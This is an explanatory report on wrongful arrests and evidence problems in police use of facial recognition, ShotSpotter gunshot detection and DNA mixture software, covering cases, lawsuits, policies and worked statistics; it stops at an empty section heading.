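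A lineup is weaker evidence of guilt when the suspect looks more like the robber than the fillers do. Suppose, for illustration, that a witness picks the suspect 60% of the time if he is the robber, and picks somebody 40% of the time if the robber is not in the lineup. In a fair lineup of six, an innocent suspect stands out no more than the fillers, so the witness picks him about 6.7% of the time. A pick is then 9 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent (60 / 6.7). If an innocent suspect would attract all the mistaken picks because he resembles the robber, a pick is only 1.5 times as likely if the suspect is guilty (60 / 40).

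| | Chance that the suspect is the robber |
|---|---|
| Before the lineup | 20% |
| After a pick from a fair lineup | 69% |
| After a pick from a lineup built around a lookalike | 27% |

In both cases, the detective sees a witness point at the suspect. Fillers who look more like him would help, but they would also make the task harder for a witness who remembers the real robber. It is better to look first for evidence that does not depend on anyone's face. For example, phone records placing the suspect near the shop might be 20 times as likely if he is the robber as if he is not. Those records alone would raise the 20% to about 83%.

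### Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (New York Times, 2020) reconstructs the investigation. A security contractor reviewed the shop's surveillance video and sent a copy to the police. In March 2019 a Michigan State Police examiner ran a still from the video through a face search. The search led to the driver's licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from suburban Farmington Hills. The state police sent the Detroit police an "Investigative Lead Report", with a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification.

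Detroit police showed the security contractor a six-photo lineup that included Williams, and she picked him. She had seen the theft only on video. Her choice was even weaker evidence than an eyewitness's because she was repeating the software's comparison, using the same footage.

In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his house in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning, he held a still from the video next to his face to show that he was not the man in it. One detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Prosecutors dropped the case about two weeks after the arrest.

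In April 2021 Williams sued the detective responsible, the city and its police chief. His lawyers say in the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the detective misled the judge by leaving important facts out of the warrant application, and that the city had no policy on face recognition at the time. Detroit adopted one in September 2019, after the search but before the arrest. The policy described a search result as an investigative lead and, in capitals, not a positive identification.

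The city settled in June 2024. It agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported, and to change its procedures. ACLU of Michigan, which also represented him, lists these terms:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely on the result of a face search, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one.
- Police may not hold a lineup on the strength of a face search alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.
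- Officers must receive training on the risks of face recognition, including its higher rate of misidentifying people of colour.
- The department must audit all cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

Acker and O'Hara (2023), in *Williams v. City of Detroit*, add that the training must continue for four years and that the court can enforce the agreement for the same period. The settlement's strictest rule is on lineups. It requires a detective to have other evidence before showing a witness the photograph, whereas a general instruction to investigate further would let the detective go straight to the witness.

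### Florida, Fargo and Milton Keynes

Later cases involved different systems and different police forces. In each one, somebody could have done a fairly simple check before the arrest.

In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. The arrest followed a facial recognition search on FACES, a network that the Pinellas County sheriff operates for other agencies. After the search, a restaurant employee picked Dillon from a lineup. In the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), his lawyers say that another employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, and that a search of licence-plate cameras had not found Dillon's car near the restaurant. They say the police had this exculpatory evidence but did not follow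 it up or tell the judge about it.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent nearly six months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota. Police in West Fargo ran a facial recognition search with Clearview AI software and passed the result to neighbouring Fargo, where Detective Lucas Heck sought a warrant. According to her complaint, as summarised from a Fox News report in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, West Fargo saw the same match but declined to seek charges because nobody had corroborated it. She says Heck failed to check travel and financial records that would have placed her in Tennessee. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that Fargo and Heck deny he relied on the match alone. In their answer to the lawsuit, they concede that Fargo had no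 written policy on facial recognition and gave no in-house training on it.

Alvi Choudhury, who lives in Southampton, spent almost ten hours in custody over a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. His solicitor, Gould, describes the case in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. Choudhury had no convictions, but the police had kept his photograph from a wrongful arrest more than four years before the burglary. The officers who came to interview him quickly agreed that he was not the suspect in the picture. If Gould is right, the police had not carefully compared the two faces or inquired whether Choudhury had been in Milton Keynes.

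A better algorithm would not prevent every wrongful arrest. In Jacksonville, a man sent an undercover officer, who he thought was a 13-year-old girl, two photographs he had copied from a stranger's Facebook page. A face search led police to the stranger, and they arrested him, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. The software had matched the face correctly, so even a perfect review of the match would have missed the mistake unless someone also asked where the photographs came from. Lipps's complaint alleges a similar problem, that police searched with the photo on a fake identity card and not with the surveillance footage.

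### How many wrongful arrests?

In June 2026 the ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States. In September Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which studies police technology, put the number at 16 or more. Both figures are minimums, and neither can be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many US arrests have followed a face search.

A case enters the count only if the suspect learns that police used the software, proves the mistake and makes it public. The AI Incident Database's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Software Causes Wrongful Arrests Without Defendant Knowledge* records that police have failed to tell defendants about such misidentifications. Someone who pleads guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail may never find out. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but the ACLU did not add her to its list until April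 2026. The ten states the ACLU named in June do not include Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 in a case discussed below.

In January 2025 the Washington Post published a review of 23 police departments that had detailed records of their face searches. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a software match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The review is a better guide to police habits than the ACLU's count because it includes arrests that nobody has challenged, though some of the people arrested may well have been guilty. Departments that keep and release detailed records may also differ from the rest, so the finding does not mean that two-thirds of American police departments make such arrests.

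Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that the most accurate algorithms now show very small differences between groups in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, but that most algorithms still misidentify people with darker skin, women and the elderly more often. According to Gould, British tests of the algorithm that searches the national police database found a false positive rate of 5.3% for Asian men and 0% for white men. These figures depend on how similar two faces must be before the system reports a match, a threshold police can adjust.

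In November 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council told forces that it had raised the match threshold because of the bias. The higher threshold reduced false positives but also lost some correct matches, and the council lowered it again later that month after operational feedback. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports this from a 2026 inspection, which could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

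### How well people check the software

Ordinary users of these systems are poor at finding the right face on a candidate list. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues asked people to decide whether a target face appeared on lists like those a passport office's software produces. Students made errors on more than half the lists with adult faces, and passport officers who used the software daily did no better. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups. Experience with the software evidently did not make people good at comparing faces, so a police force that describes its reviewers as experienced users has not shown that they are accurate.

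The newest experiment also suggests that background information can mislead people more than a similarity score does. Stewart and Kukucka's participants, described in the first section, accused the candidate with the top score no more often than the others. In another part of the study, the researchers randomly assigned short biographies to the candidates. Participants thought the candidate with the incriminating biography looked most like the culprit, and they wrongly picked that candidate most often. New York's procedure could expose reviewers to this effect, since the detective's background check comes before the peer review. A supervisor could easily prevent this by withholding the result of the check until the reviewers have recorded their opinions.

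People and software can still do better together than either alone. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave 57 facial examiners 20 difficult pairs of photographs and asked how confident they were that each pair showed the same person. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the median examiner scored 0.93 and the best algorithm 0.96. Combining one examiner's ratings with the algorithm's gave more accurate results than either the algorithm alone or two examiners together.

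This seems to contradict the experiments by Carragher and Hancock, in which people with a program's help never matched the program alone. The results probably differ because of how the two opinions were combined. Carragher and Hancock's participants saw the program's answer and then decided how much weight to give it, which they did badly. Phillips and colleagues' examiners never saw the algorithm's ratings, which were combined with theirs by calculation. A police force that wanted the same benefit would have its examiner record a rating before seeing any score.

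It would also need trained examiners. Students in the same study scored 0.68, so a detective who glances at two pictures may add very little. The study's algorithms are now several generations out of date, and a modern one might gain less from human help. Participants compared pairs, not long candidate lists, so the size of the gain in a real search is uncertain.

### "Investigative lead only"

Police departments commonly tell officers that a face match is only a lead. The New York and Detroit departments both do this, but their rules require different next steps.

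| | New York, February 2026 | Detroit, after the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| When police may search | To identify suspects in any crime, as well as victims, witnesses, and missing or dead people | Suspected violent crimes and home invasions |
| What an arrest requires | Other evidence that, with the match, establishes probable cause | More than a match, and more than a match plus a lineup that directly followed it |
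| Whether a lineup may follow | The rules of use do not mention lineups | Only with independent and reliable evidence first |
| Who enforces the rules | The department, through discipline | The department, and a federal court until 2028 |

The NYPD states that it has never arrested anyone "solely based on facial recognition results". That can be literally true even if the department has the same problem Detroit had. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described. The victim had picked him from a photo lineup after a face search, the New York Times reported that August, so the arrest was not based "solely" on the search.

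Detroit's history suggests that a warning is not enough. The city's 2019 policy of treating a face match only as a lead was in force in February 2023, when officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. They had followed a face search with a lineup, which the policy allowed.

Detroit police made 136 face searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. Biometric Update attributes part of the decline to the lawsuits and the settlement, although it began before the settlement. Nine searches are too few to show whether the new rules prevent mistakes. The rules may have made officers more careful or made the tool too much trouble to use. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police board, was content either way and said facial recognition should be a "last resort".

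British police use facial recognition far more, making over 300,000 search requests a year, and also treat a match as a lead. The inspectorate of constabulary published its review of the practice in late 2026, alongside a government survey of 779 users of the national police database. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of the officers surveyed thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

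The inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it, and that in a small number of cases this had led to inappropriate action. *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, an earlier government summary of the bias tests, had stated that police trusted their training and procedures to protect the public.

Few forces would have noticed the problem. They are supposed to audit 1% of their search records, but LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only two forces in England and Wales had audited the correct number. Ten had audited more than required, seven had no auditor, and 22 had submitted incomplete figures or none. The inspectors recommended that every force adopt a policy by mid-2027 and that the government consider new legislation. European Union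 law, covered in a later section, already limits what police may do on the basis of a biometric match alone.

### The case for the tool

Police value face searches mainly because they are fast and can produce a name when there is no other lead. South Wales Police found that an identification typically took about 14 days without the software and minutes with it, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023). In one example from the factsheet, Craig Walters followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police searched with security camera images, including some from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. He received a life sentence in 2021. Officers also use the software to identify missing people and the dead, where a mistake will not send an innocent person to jail.

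Before facial recognition, a force would often circulate a suspect's picture to the media and ask the public for names. Such appeals can also lead to mistaken identifications, and they show the suspect's face to the public. HMICFRS's statement *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* says the software has reduced the need for these appeals, and calls it valuable and proportionate when police use it properly.

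The evidence of overall benefit is weaker than the individual successes suggest. British inspectors found that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance, because they had not kept the necessary records. The 14-day figure measures how long it takes to get a name, not whether the name was right. A fair assessment would follow a random sample of searches and record how many led to a correct identification, a wrong one or nothing, and how many of the correct identifications the police would have made without the search. Individual cases, such as Walters, which supporters can cite, and Williams, which critics can cite, do not show what usually happens.

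Some critics would ban police facial recognition whatever such a study found. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, repeats the long-standing position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous even if it is fully accurate. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using it. Detroit's rule on lineups is a compromise, and Indiana has enacted a similar one. The rule lets police use the tool in cases like Walters's but blocks the sequence that led to Williams's arrest. It also means that police will sometimes have the right name but no other evidence, and will have to leave a guilty person alone.

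### Who was sued and who paid

People who sue over these arrests in the United States usually name the detective and the city or county. They mainly claim that the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids arrests without probable cause. Many add state-law claims for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

A detective sued over a wrongful arrest has two strong defences. The first is that a judge approved the warrant. Detectives can usually rely on that approval, which is why Williams and Dillon both say that police kept important facts from the judge. The second is qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. Because there are few earlier rulings on face searches, an officer could argue that no court had made clear what was unlawful.

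A ruling in Kentucky in November 2026 may weaken that argument. Osorio had been jailed over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented it. He sued the detective who had identified him. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective did not have qualified immunity at this stage. Osorio still has to prove that the detective relied on the match alone. The ruling also leaves open how much corroboration is enough, including whether a tainted lineup counts.

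Under federal civil rights law, a city is liable for an officer's violation only if the plaintiff shows that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train its officers caused it. Fargo's admission that it had neither a policy nor training may therefore matter more to Lipps's case than anything about the algorithm. She is seeking $10 million. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that she wants punitive damages from Heck personally as well as damages from the city.

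Training is also the central issue in Jason Killinger's suit against Reno. The Peppermill Casino's system had flagged him as a man the casino had banned, and an officer arrested him in 2023 although the name on his driver's licence was not the banned man's. The officer suggested that someone at the state motor vehicle department might have helped him get the licence. A detective later watched body-camera footage of the banned man and concluded that he and Killinger were different people. Court records show her superiors ordered her not to write a report saying the arrest was wrong. The casino settled, but Killinger's claim against the city continues.

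So far, the money has come from a city and from a business that used the software. Williams, Dillon and Lipps did not sue the companies that made it. Suing those companies would be hard because federal civil rights law applies mainly to people acting with government authority, and a software supplier can argue that it sold a tool and made no arrest. Lawyers could try a product liability claim instead, but they would have to show that the product was defective, and a search that returns a lookalike is working as designed.

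Vendors also use contracts to protect themselves from blame. Randal Quran Reid spent nearly a week in jail after police in Georgia arrested him on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The Louisiana agency behind the warrant had signed a contract with Clearview AI acknowledging that officers must do further research to verify any identity the system suggested. This lets the company blame the officer who skipped the research. Public agencies also place responsibility on one another. The Pinellas County sheriff answered Dillon's lawsuit by saying that FACES results are never "matches" and that the agency receiving them must investigate independently. Fargo, which received its result from West Fargo, emphasises that other agencies ran the searches.

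## Gunshot detection alerts used as evidence

A gunshot detection system listens for loud bangs and tells police where someone may have fired a gun. A company now named SoundThinking sells one such system, ShotSpotter, which about 150 American cities had installed by 2023. The company's own employees review the software's output before police see it.

### From a bang to an alert

The physicist Robert Showen founded ShotSpotter in 1996 (Kornei, American Physical Society). The City and County of San Francisco (2021) describes a network of about 20 to 25 sensors per square mile. When several sensors pick up a sharp noise, the system calculates where it came from using the times the sound reached them. Software then proposes a label, such as gunshot or firework. In systems of this kind, the recording sent for review runs from two seconds before the noise to four seconds after it, according to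 the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Police Technology*.

In WTTW News' *What's the Human Role in ShotSpotter Gunfire Detection System?*, the company's chief executive explains that the software discards noises it rates as certainly not gunfire and passes the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer replays the sound from several sensors, looks at the waveforms and decides within 30 to 45 seconds. If the reviewer labels the sound gunfire, the police receive an alert, usually within a minute of the shot.

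Until 2011 the company left this review to police and emergency dispatchers. According to the Associated Press' *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech*, Paul Greene, an employee who often testifies about the system, said in 2013 that it had sometimes given false positives because "it doesn't have an ear to listen".

### What arrival times can show

Suppose two sensors, A and B, stand 600 metres apart, and A records a bang one second before B. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so the source is 340 metres closer to A. If the source lies on the straight line between the sensors, it is 130 metres from A and 470 from B. But a source 300 metres from A and 640 from B would produce the same delay. All the possible points form a curve called a hyperbola. A third sensor gives a second curve, and the source lies where the two cross.

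Buildings can distort the result. If a wall blocks the direct sound to B and the echo travels an extra 100 metres, the sound arrives about 0.3 seconds late. The calculated point on the line then moves 50 metres towards A. Extra sensors help reveal the error because one bad arrival time will be inconsistent with the others.

The company gives a margin of 25 metres around the point on the map, which is too wide to distinguish a shot fired inside a car from one fired in the next lane. The sound's arrival times also do not show what made it.

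### The alert and the forensic report

Police or prosecutors can later ask the company for a detailed forensic report, which an employee prepares by analysing the recordings again.

| | Real-time alert | Forensic report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Send officers to the scene | Support an investigation or testimony |
| Timing | Within about a minute | Later, on request |
| What the analyst may know | The recordings and the software's label | Also what the police think happened |
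| What a test should measure | How often reviewers mislabel gunshots and other bangs at working speed | How accurately analysts locate and count shots, and whether the police account influences them |

A reviewer deciding whether to send officers can reasonably label an uncertain sound a gunshot, because missing a real shooting may leave a wounded person without help. A jury needs a stricter standard. Good results in a test of alerts for dispatch would therefore be weak evidence that the alerts are reliable enough for trial.

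Vice's *Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence From Gunshot-Detecting AI* (2021) describes two cases that show the risk in re-analysis. In one, police in Rochester, New York, shot Silvon Simmons in 2016 and charged him with firing first. ShotSpotter's software had attributed the sounds to a helicopter. After police contacted the company, an analyst found four gunshots, the number the police had fired. Police then asked Paul Greene, a ShotSpotter employee, to look for more, and he found a fifth. A jury acquitted Simmons of attempted murder, and a judge overturned his conviction for gun possession, citing ShotSpotter's unreliability.

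In Chicago in 2018, an alert reported two shots near where a federal agent had been wounded. Police asked for a further search, and the analyst, Greene, found five more shots from near a doorway where the defendant, Ernesto Godinez, had stood. The extra shots may have been real, since the first search is quick and automatic and could have missed them. But an analyst who knows that police expect more gunfire may be biased toward finding it, just as a fingerprint verifier may be biased by knowing the first examiner's answer. The company could have a second analyst review the recordings without seeing the police account.

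### The prosecution of Michael Williams

On 31 May 2020, during unrest in Chicago after the police murder of George Floyd, 65-year-old Michael Williams gave a lift to Safarian Herring, a young man he knew by sight. Someone shot Herring, and Williams drove him to hospital. Herring died about two days later. Williams told police that another vehicle had pulled up beside his car before the shot.

Nineteen ShotSpotter sensors had picked up a bang at 11:46 that night. The software classified it as a firework, with almost 99% confidence according to the *Amended Complaint* (2022) that the MacArthur Justice Center filed for Williams in a later civil suit. A reviewer changed the label to gunshot. The alert's map placed the sound near the corner of East 63rd Street and South Stony Island Avenue, and police found video of Williams's car driving through the intersection.

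A detective wrote that the technology had "pinpointed the gunshot's exact location" in the lane where Williams was driving. The alert included a warning that its locations were approximate and that investigators should corroborate them with evidence such as shell casings and witness statements. According to the complaint, the medical examiner had found no evidence of a close-range shot, and a laboratory had found no gunshot residue on the passenger headrest. Police arrested Williams on 28 August, and a grand jury indicted him for first-degree murder.

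The prosecution's case depended on the shot having come from inside the car. Even if the alert's label and location were right, it could not establish that, because the margin of error also covered the neighbouring lane. To rule out the car in that lane, prosecutors relied on video in which its windows appeared to be up, according to the Associated Press's *Police jailed a man for murder; algorithm was key evidence* (2021). The company's contract with the police also included a warning against relying on the system, in most cases, to detect shots inside vehicles.

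In April 2021 Williams's public defenders requested a hearing on whether experts generally accept the method. This is the *Frye* test, which Illinois courts use instead of federal Rule 702. Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence in June, so the judge never ruled on it. In July they told the court they did not have enough evidence, and the judge dismissed the charge after Williams had spent nearly 11 months in jail.

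The company takes credit for his release. It says that when it learned of the prosecutors' theory, it told them, unprompted, that the acoustic evidence did not support a shot inside the car. His lawyer, Brendan Max, told the Associated Press that prosecutors never passed on the company's warning.

### Who changed what

Much of the later argument concerned edits to the alert. Court filings and corrected press reports establish the following.

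| Item | What changed | Who and when | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Firework to gunshot | A company reviewer, within a minute of detection | The company says the reviewer checked the audio |
| Street address | Moved about a mile, to the street where Williams was driving | Walter Collier, a company engineer, in the forensic report of 8 February 2021 | The coordinates fell in a large park whose official address is a mile away |
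| Map position | It stayed around the same intersection | Nobody | None needed |

Vice originally reported that ShotSpotter had moved the coordinates to where Williams's car had been. ShotSpotter sued for defamation. Its *Motion for Leave to File Surreply* (2022) listed several publications that had corrected the claim, and the Associated Press clarified its story. Vice's lawyer replied that the difference between an address and coordinates did not change the gist of the reporting, but Vice later added a note accepting that both reports had identified the same intersection.

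The company was right about the coordinates, and its explanation for the wrong address is plausible. The error should still have made the detective hesitate before calling the location exact.

The change of label is harder to judge. The reviewer may well have been right, since Williams said that someone fired at his car on that avenue. The reviewer also acted almost three months before police arrested Williams, so could not have been trying to fit the sound to a case against him. But the company explained the change by saying that someone checked the audio, without identifying what in the recording justified overruling the software. Williams's lawyers could see that a person had overruled it, but the explanation gave them nothing specific to test.

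### When a reviewer overrules the software

The company says its reviewers agree with the software more than 90% of the time. That figure does not show whether they improve the results. If the software sorts 1,000 sounds into gunshots and other noises and gets 80 wrong, and reviewers then overrule it 100 times, the agreement rate is 90% whether their changes mostly correct errors or mostly add them.

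| Overrulings that are correct | Software errors fixed | New errors added | Total errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 40 of 100 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Human review reduces the total number of errors only if more than half of the reviewers' overrulings are correct. Review could still be worthwhile below that point if reviewers caught many shootings that the software missed, even if they also added false alarms. Reviewers who can correct the software can also introduce new errors, and the rate at which they agree with the software does not measure those errors.

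Reviewers' working conditions make mistakes likely. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice-recognition scientist, warned in an Associated Press story summarised by NCJA, a criminal justice association, that people under great pressure are more likely to make mistakes. The MacArthur Justice Center says reviewers need only a high school degree and a year of call centre or customer service experience.

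A useful log would keep the original recording, the software's label and score, the reviewer's identity, and each edit's time, content and reason. During the first minute, the reviewer could choose a reason, such as a similar sharp onset at several sensors, from a short list and add detail after sending the alert. For later edits, the log should also show who asked for the change and what they told the analyst. Such records would protect careful reviewers too. Because the company still had both reports, it could answer the accusation that it had moved the gunfire to fit the police case.

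A reviewer can give a sensible written reason for a wrong label. To learn which reasons deserve trust, the company could slip recordings of known gunshots and fireworks into the reviewers' queue, block the resulting alerts before they reach police, and check which logged reasons accompany correct labels.

### What Chicago police found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Of these, 41,830 had a recorded outcome. Police reported evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome.

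The Inspector General could match 1,056 alerts to reports of street stops. Officers stopped 1,740 people after these alerts and recovered at least one gun after 152 of the alerts. The true number of stops was probably higher, because a further 1,366 reports mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert. Some officers cited the general frequency of alerts in a neighbourhood as a reason to stop or pat down someone there.

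Police can fail to find evidence of a real shooting, so these figures do not mean that 90% of the alerts were false alarms. A gunman can drive away before police arrive, a revolver does not eject its casings, and officers can miss a casing in long grass. Chicago Tribune (2024) describes an alert in which the system detected real shots, but officers took more than half an hour to arrive and found Areanah Preston, an off-duty officer, shot dead on her lawn. If the gunman had missed, they might have found nothing. The digital rights group EFF (2021) quotes the deputy inspector general, Deborah Witzburg, as saying that the report was "not about technological accuracy".

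An empty street doesn't confirm an alert either. Supporters sometimes argue that residents rarely report gunfire, and the Inspector General cites research that found only 12.4% of shooting incidents in Washington, DC, led to an emergency call. But that research used ShotSpotter's own data, so any false alerts would have counted as unreported shootings.

The study is better evidence of how useful the alerts were to police. Officers responded about 50,000 times, expecting an armed person, but seldom documented a gun crime. False alarms can also be dangerous. In another incident the Tribune describes, officers were looking for a gunman after an alert probably set off by fireworks, and one fired towards a boy who had just set off a firecracker.

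### The 97% accuracy claim

ShotSpotter (2021) claimed 97% accuracy across all its customers for 2019, with false positives making up less than 0.5% of reported gunfire. According to the MacArthur Justice Center, the company counted an alert as a mistake only if a police department reported it as one and the company agreed. A company executive told Vice that the accuracy figures come from recorded detections, and that police may find no evidence even when someone has fired a gun.

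If 1,000 alerts had outcomes like Chicago's, police would find evidence of a gun crime after 109 of them and none after the other 891. If police reported four of those 891 as mistakes, the company's method would give a false positive rate of 0.4%. Counting every unconfirmed alert as false would give a rate of 89% from the same police records.

A controlled test would settle more. Testers would fire guns at known places and times, set off fireworks nearby, and record what the software and the reviewers each reported. A 1999 trial in Redwood City, California, measured how often the system detected test shots but not how often other noises triggered it, according to Brighton Park Neighborhood Council, Lucy Parsons Labs and Organized Communities Against Deportations' *Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2021), a brief supporting Williams. The brief also quotes a company letter stating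 that nobody had done live-fire testing in Chicago before the service began.

Courts have often accepted the evidence anyway. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), by Williams's public defender, counts more than 200 criminal trials that used it and argues that nobody had shown the method to work. Later research on whether the system reduces shootings does not establish whether its alerts are accurate, since a city could have perfectly accurate alerts and no fall in crime.

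### Chicago in 2026

Mayor Brandon Johnson switched off Chicago's system in September 2024, although the city council voted to keep it and the police superintendent supported it. Homicides in the areas it had covered fell by about 32% between January and late September 2025. This decline undercuts predictions of a wave of violence, but is not evidence that removing the sensors helped, because fatal shootings also fell across the city.

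In early 2026 the city agreed to pay Williams $500,000, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*. The judgment includes no finding that his claims were valid or that the city was responsible, and he had not sued the company.

The company still sells ShotSpotter and offers expert witnesses for court. Chicago has considered replacing it and asked for a system that covers the whole city and reports incidents within 60 seconds with 95% accuracy. The company already claimed 97% accuracy for ShotSpotter, so the 95% requirement will mean little unless the city also decides who checks the alerts and how to count those where officers find nothing.

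## Software that interprets DNA mixtures

Laboratories bought software to interpret DNA mixtures because analysts often can't work out by eye what the data mean. An analyst who doubts the software's result therefore often can't check it by looking at the data again, the way a reviewer can replay a gunshot recording. Most American disputes over the software involve STRmix, which government laboratories in New Zealand and South Australia developed, or TrueAllele, which the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics makes. Both programs calculate how well different combinations of DNA profiles would explain a mixture, a method called probabilistic genotyping.

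### Why a mixture is hard to read

A forensic DNA profile covers a set of locations on the genome, often 15 or more, where people tend to differ. At each location a person inherits one version, or allele, from each parent, and alleles vary in length. The laboratory makes millions of copies of these stretches of DNA, and a machine sorts the copies by length and plots them as peaks on a chart. A peak's position shows the allele's length, and its height roughly indicates how much of that DNA was in the sample.

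If one person left the DNA, each location has one or two peaks and an analyst can read off the profile. Two people can produce four peaks at one location. If they left similar amounts of DNA, there are six ways to divide those peaks between a first person and a second, and the chart does not show which is right. With 15 such locations, there would be 6<sup>15</sup>, or about 470 billion, combinations.

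The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) describes further problems with small samples. An allele may fail to register (drop-out), or a stray fragment from contamination may appear (drop-in). The copying process also creates "stutter", small false peaks beside the real ones, which can hide a minor contributor's alleles or look just like them.

Laboratories traditionally ignored peaks below a fixed height and declared many mixtures unsuitable for comparison. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, a trial judge's ruling on STRmix, Lemieux (2025) notes that unaided analysts can rarely handle anything more complicated than a simple two-person mixture.

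### How the software weighs explanations

The analyst enters the chart data and the number of people who contributed. The program proposes a genotype, or pair of alleles, for each contributor at each location. It also proposes how much DNA each person left and how degraded it was. It then calculates the peaks these values would produce and scores how closely they match the real ones.

It then changes the proposal slightly and scores it again. The program keeps changes that improve the fit and sometimes keeps one that worsens it, which prevents it from settling on the first decent explanation. Statisticians call this method Markov chain Monte Carlo. STRmix runs eight of these searches, or chains, at once and ignores the first 100,000 accepted steps. It weights each set of genotypes by its share of the remaining steps.

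According to DiFiore (2022) in *People v Wakefield*, the leading New York ruling, TrueAllele works out the possible genotypes without using any known person's profile. It compares them with the suspect's only afterwards. This order guards against the FBI's mistake in the Mayfield case, where an examiner used the suspect's clear print to decide what the unclear mark showed.

### The likelihood ratio at one location

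The final output is a likelihood ratio, which compares two hypotheses about the evidence. The prosecution hypothesis is usually that the suspect contributed to the mixture, and the defence hypothesis is that an unknown, unrelated person did.

Suppose a clear sample from one person has two alleles at a location, A and B. In the relevant population, A makes up 10% of alleles and B makes up 5%. The suspect has both. If he left the DNA, the laboratory was certain to find this genotype. If someone else did, that person had to have it by chance. He could have inherited A from his mother and B from his father, or the other way round, so the probability is 2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01. The likelihood ratio is

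1 / (2 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 100.

With a less clear sample, the program spreads its weight over several genotypes. The general formula is

LR = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> P(*S*<sub>i</sub> | prosecution hypothesis) / Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> P(*S*<sub>i</sub> | defence hypothesis),

where *S*<sub>i</sub> is one possible set of genotypes and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight. If the program gives half the weight to the suspect's genotype and half to another that is equally rare, only the first half counts towards the prosecution hypothesis. An unknown person could have either genotype, so the ratio is

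0.5 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 50.

If 9% of people had the second genotype, the ratio would drop to 10, because a common alternative is easier to explain by chance.

The program multiplies the ratios from all the locations, on the assumption that a person's alleles at one location do not help predict those at another. Fifteen ratios of 100 multiply to 10<sup>30</sup>. Fifteen ratios of 50 multiply to about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is about 33,000 times smaller. Small differences in how two programs assign their weights can therefore produce very different results.

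A likelihood ratio of 100 means that the DNA data are 100 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unrelated person did, not that the suspect is 100 times more likely than someone else to have left the DNA. If 1,000 other people could equally well have left it, the odds that the suspect left it are 1 to 1,000 before the DNA result is considered, and a ratio of 100 raises them to 1 to 10. Courts often confuse the two meanings. DiFiore reports one result as meaning that it was "5.88 billion times more probable" that the defendant was a contributor than an unrelated black person. The correct statement is that the DNA data were 5.88 billion times more probable if he contributed than if an unrelated person did.

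### How the analyst's assumptions move the result

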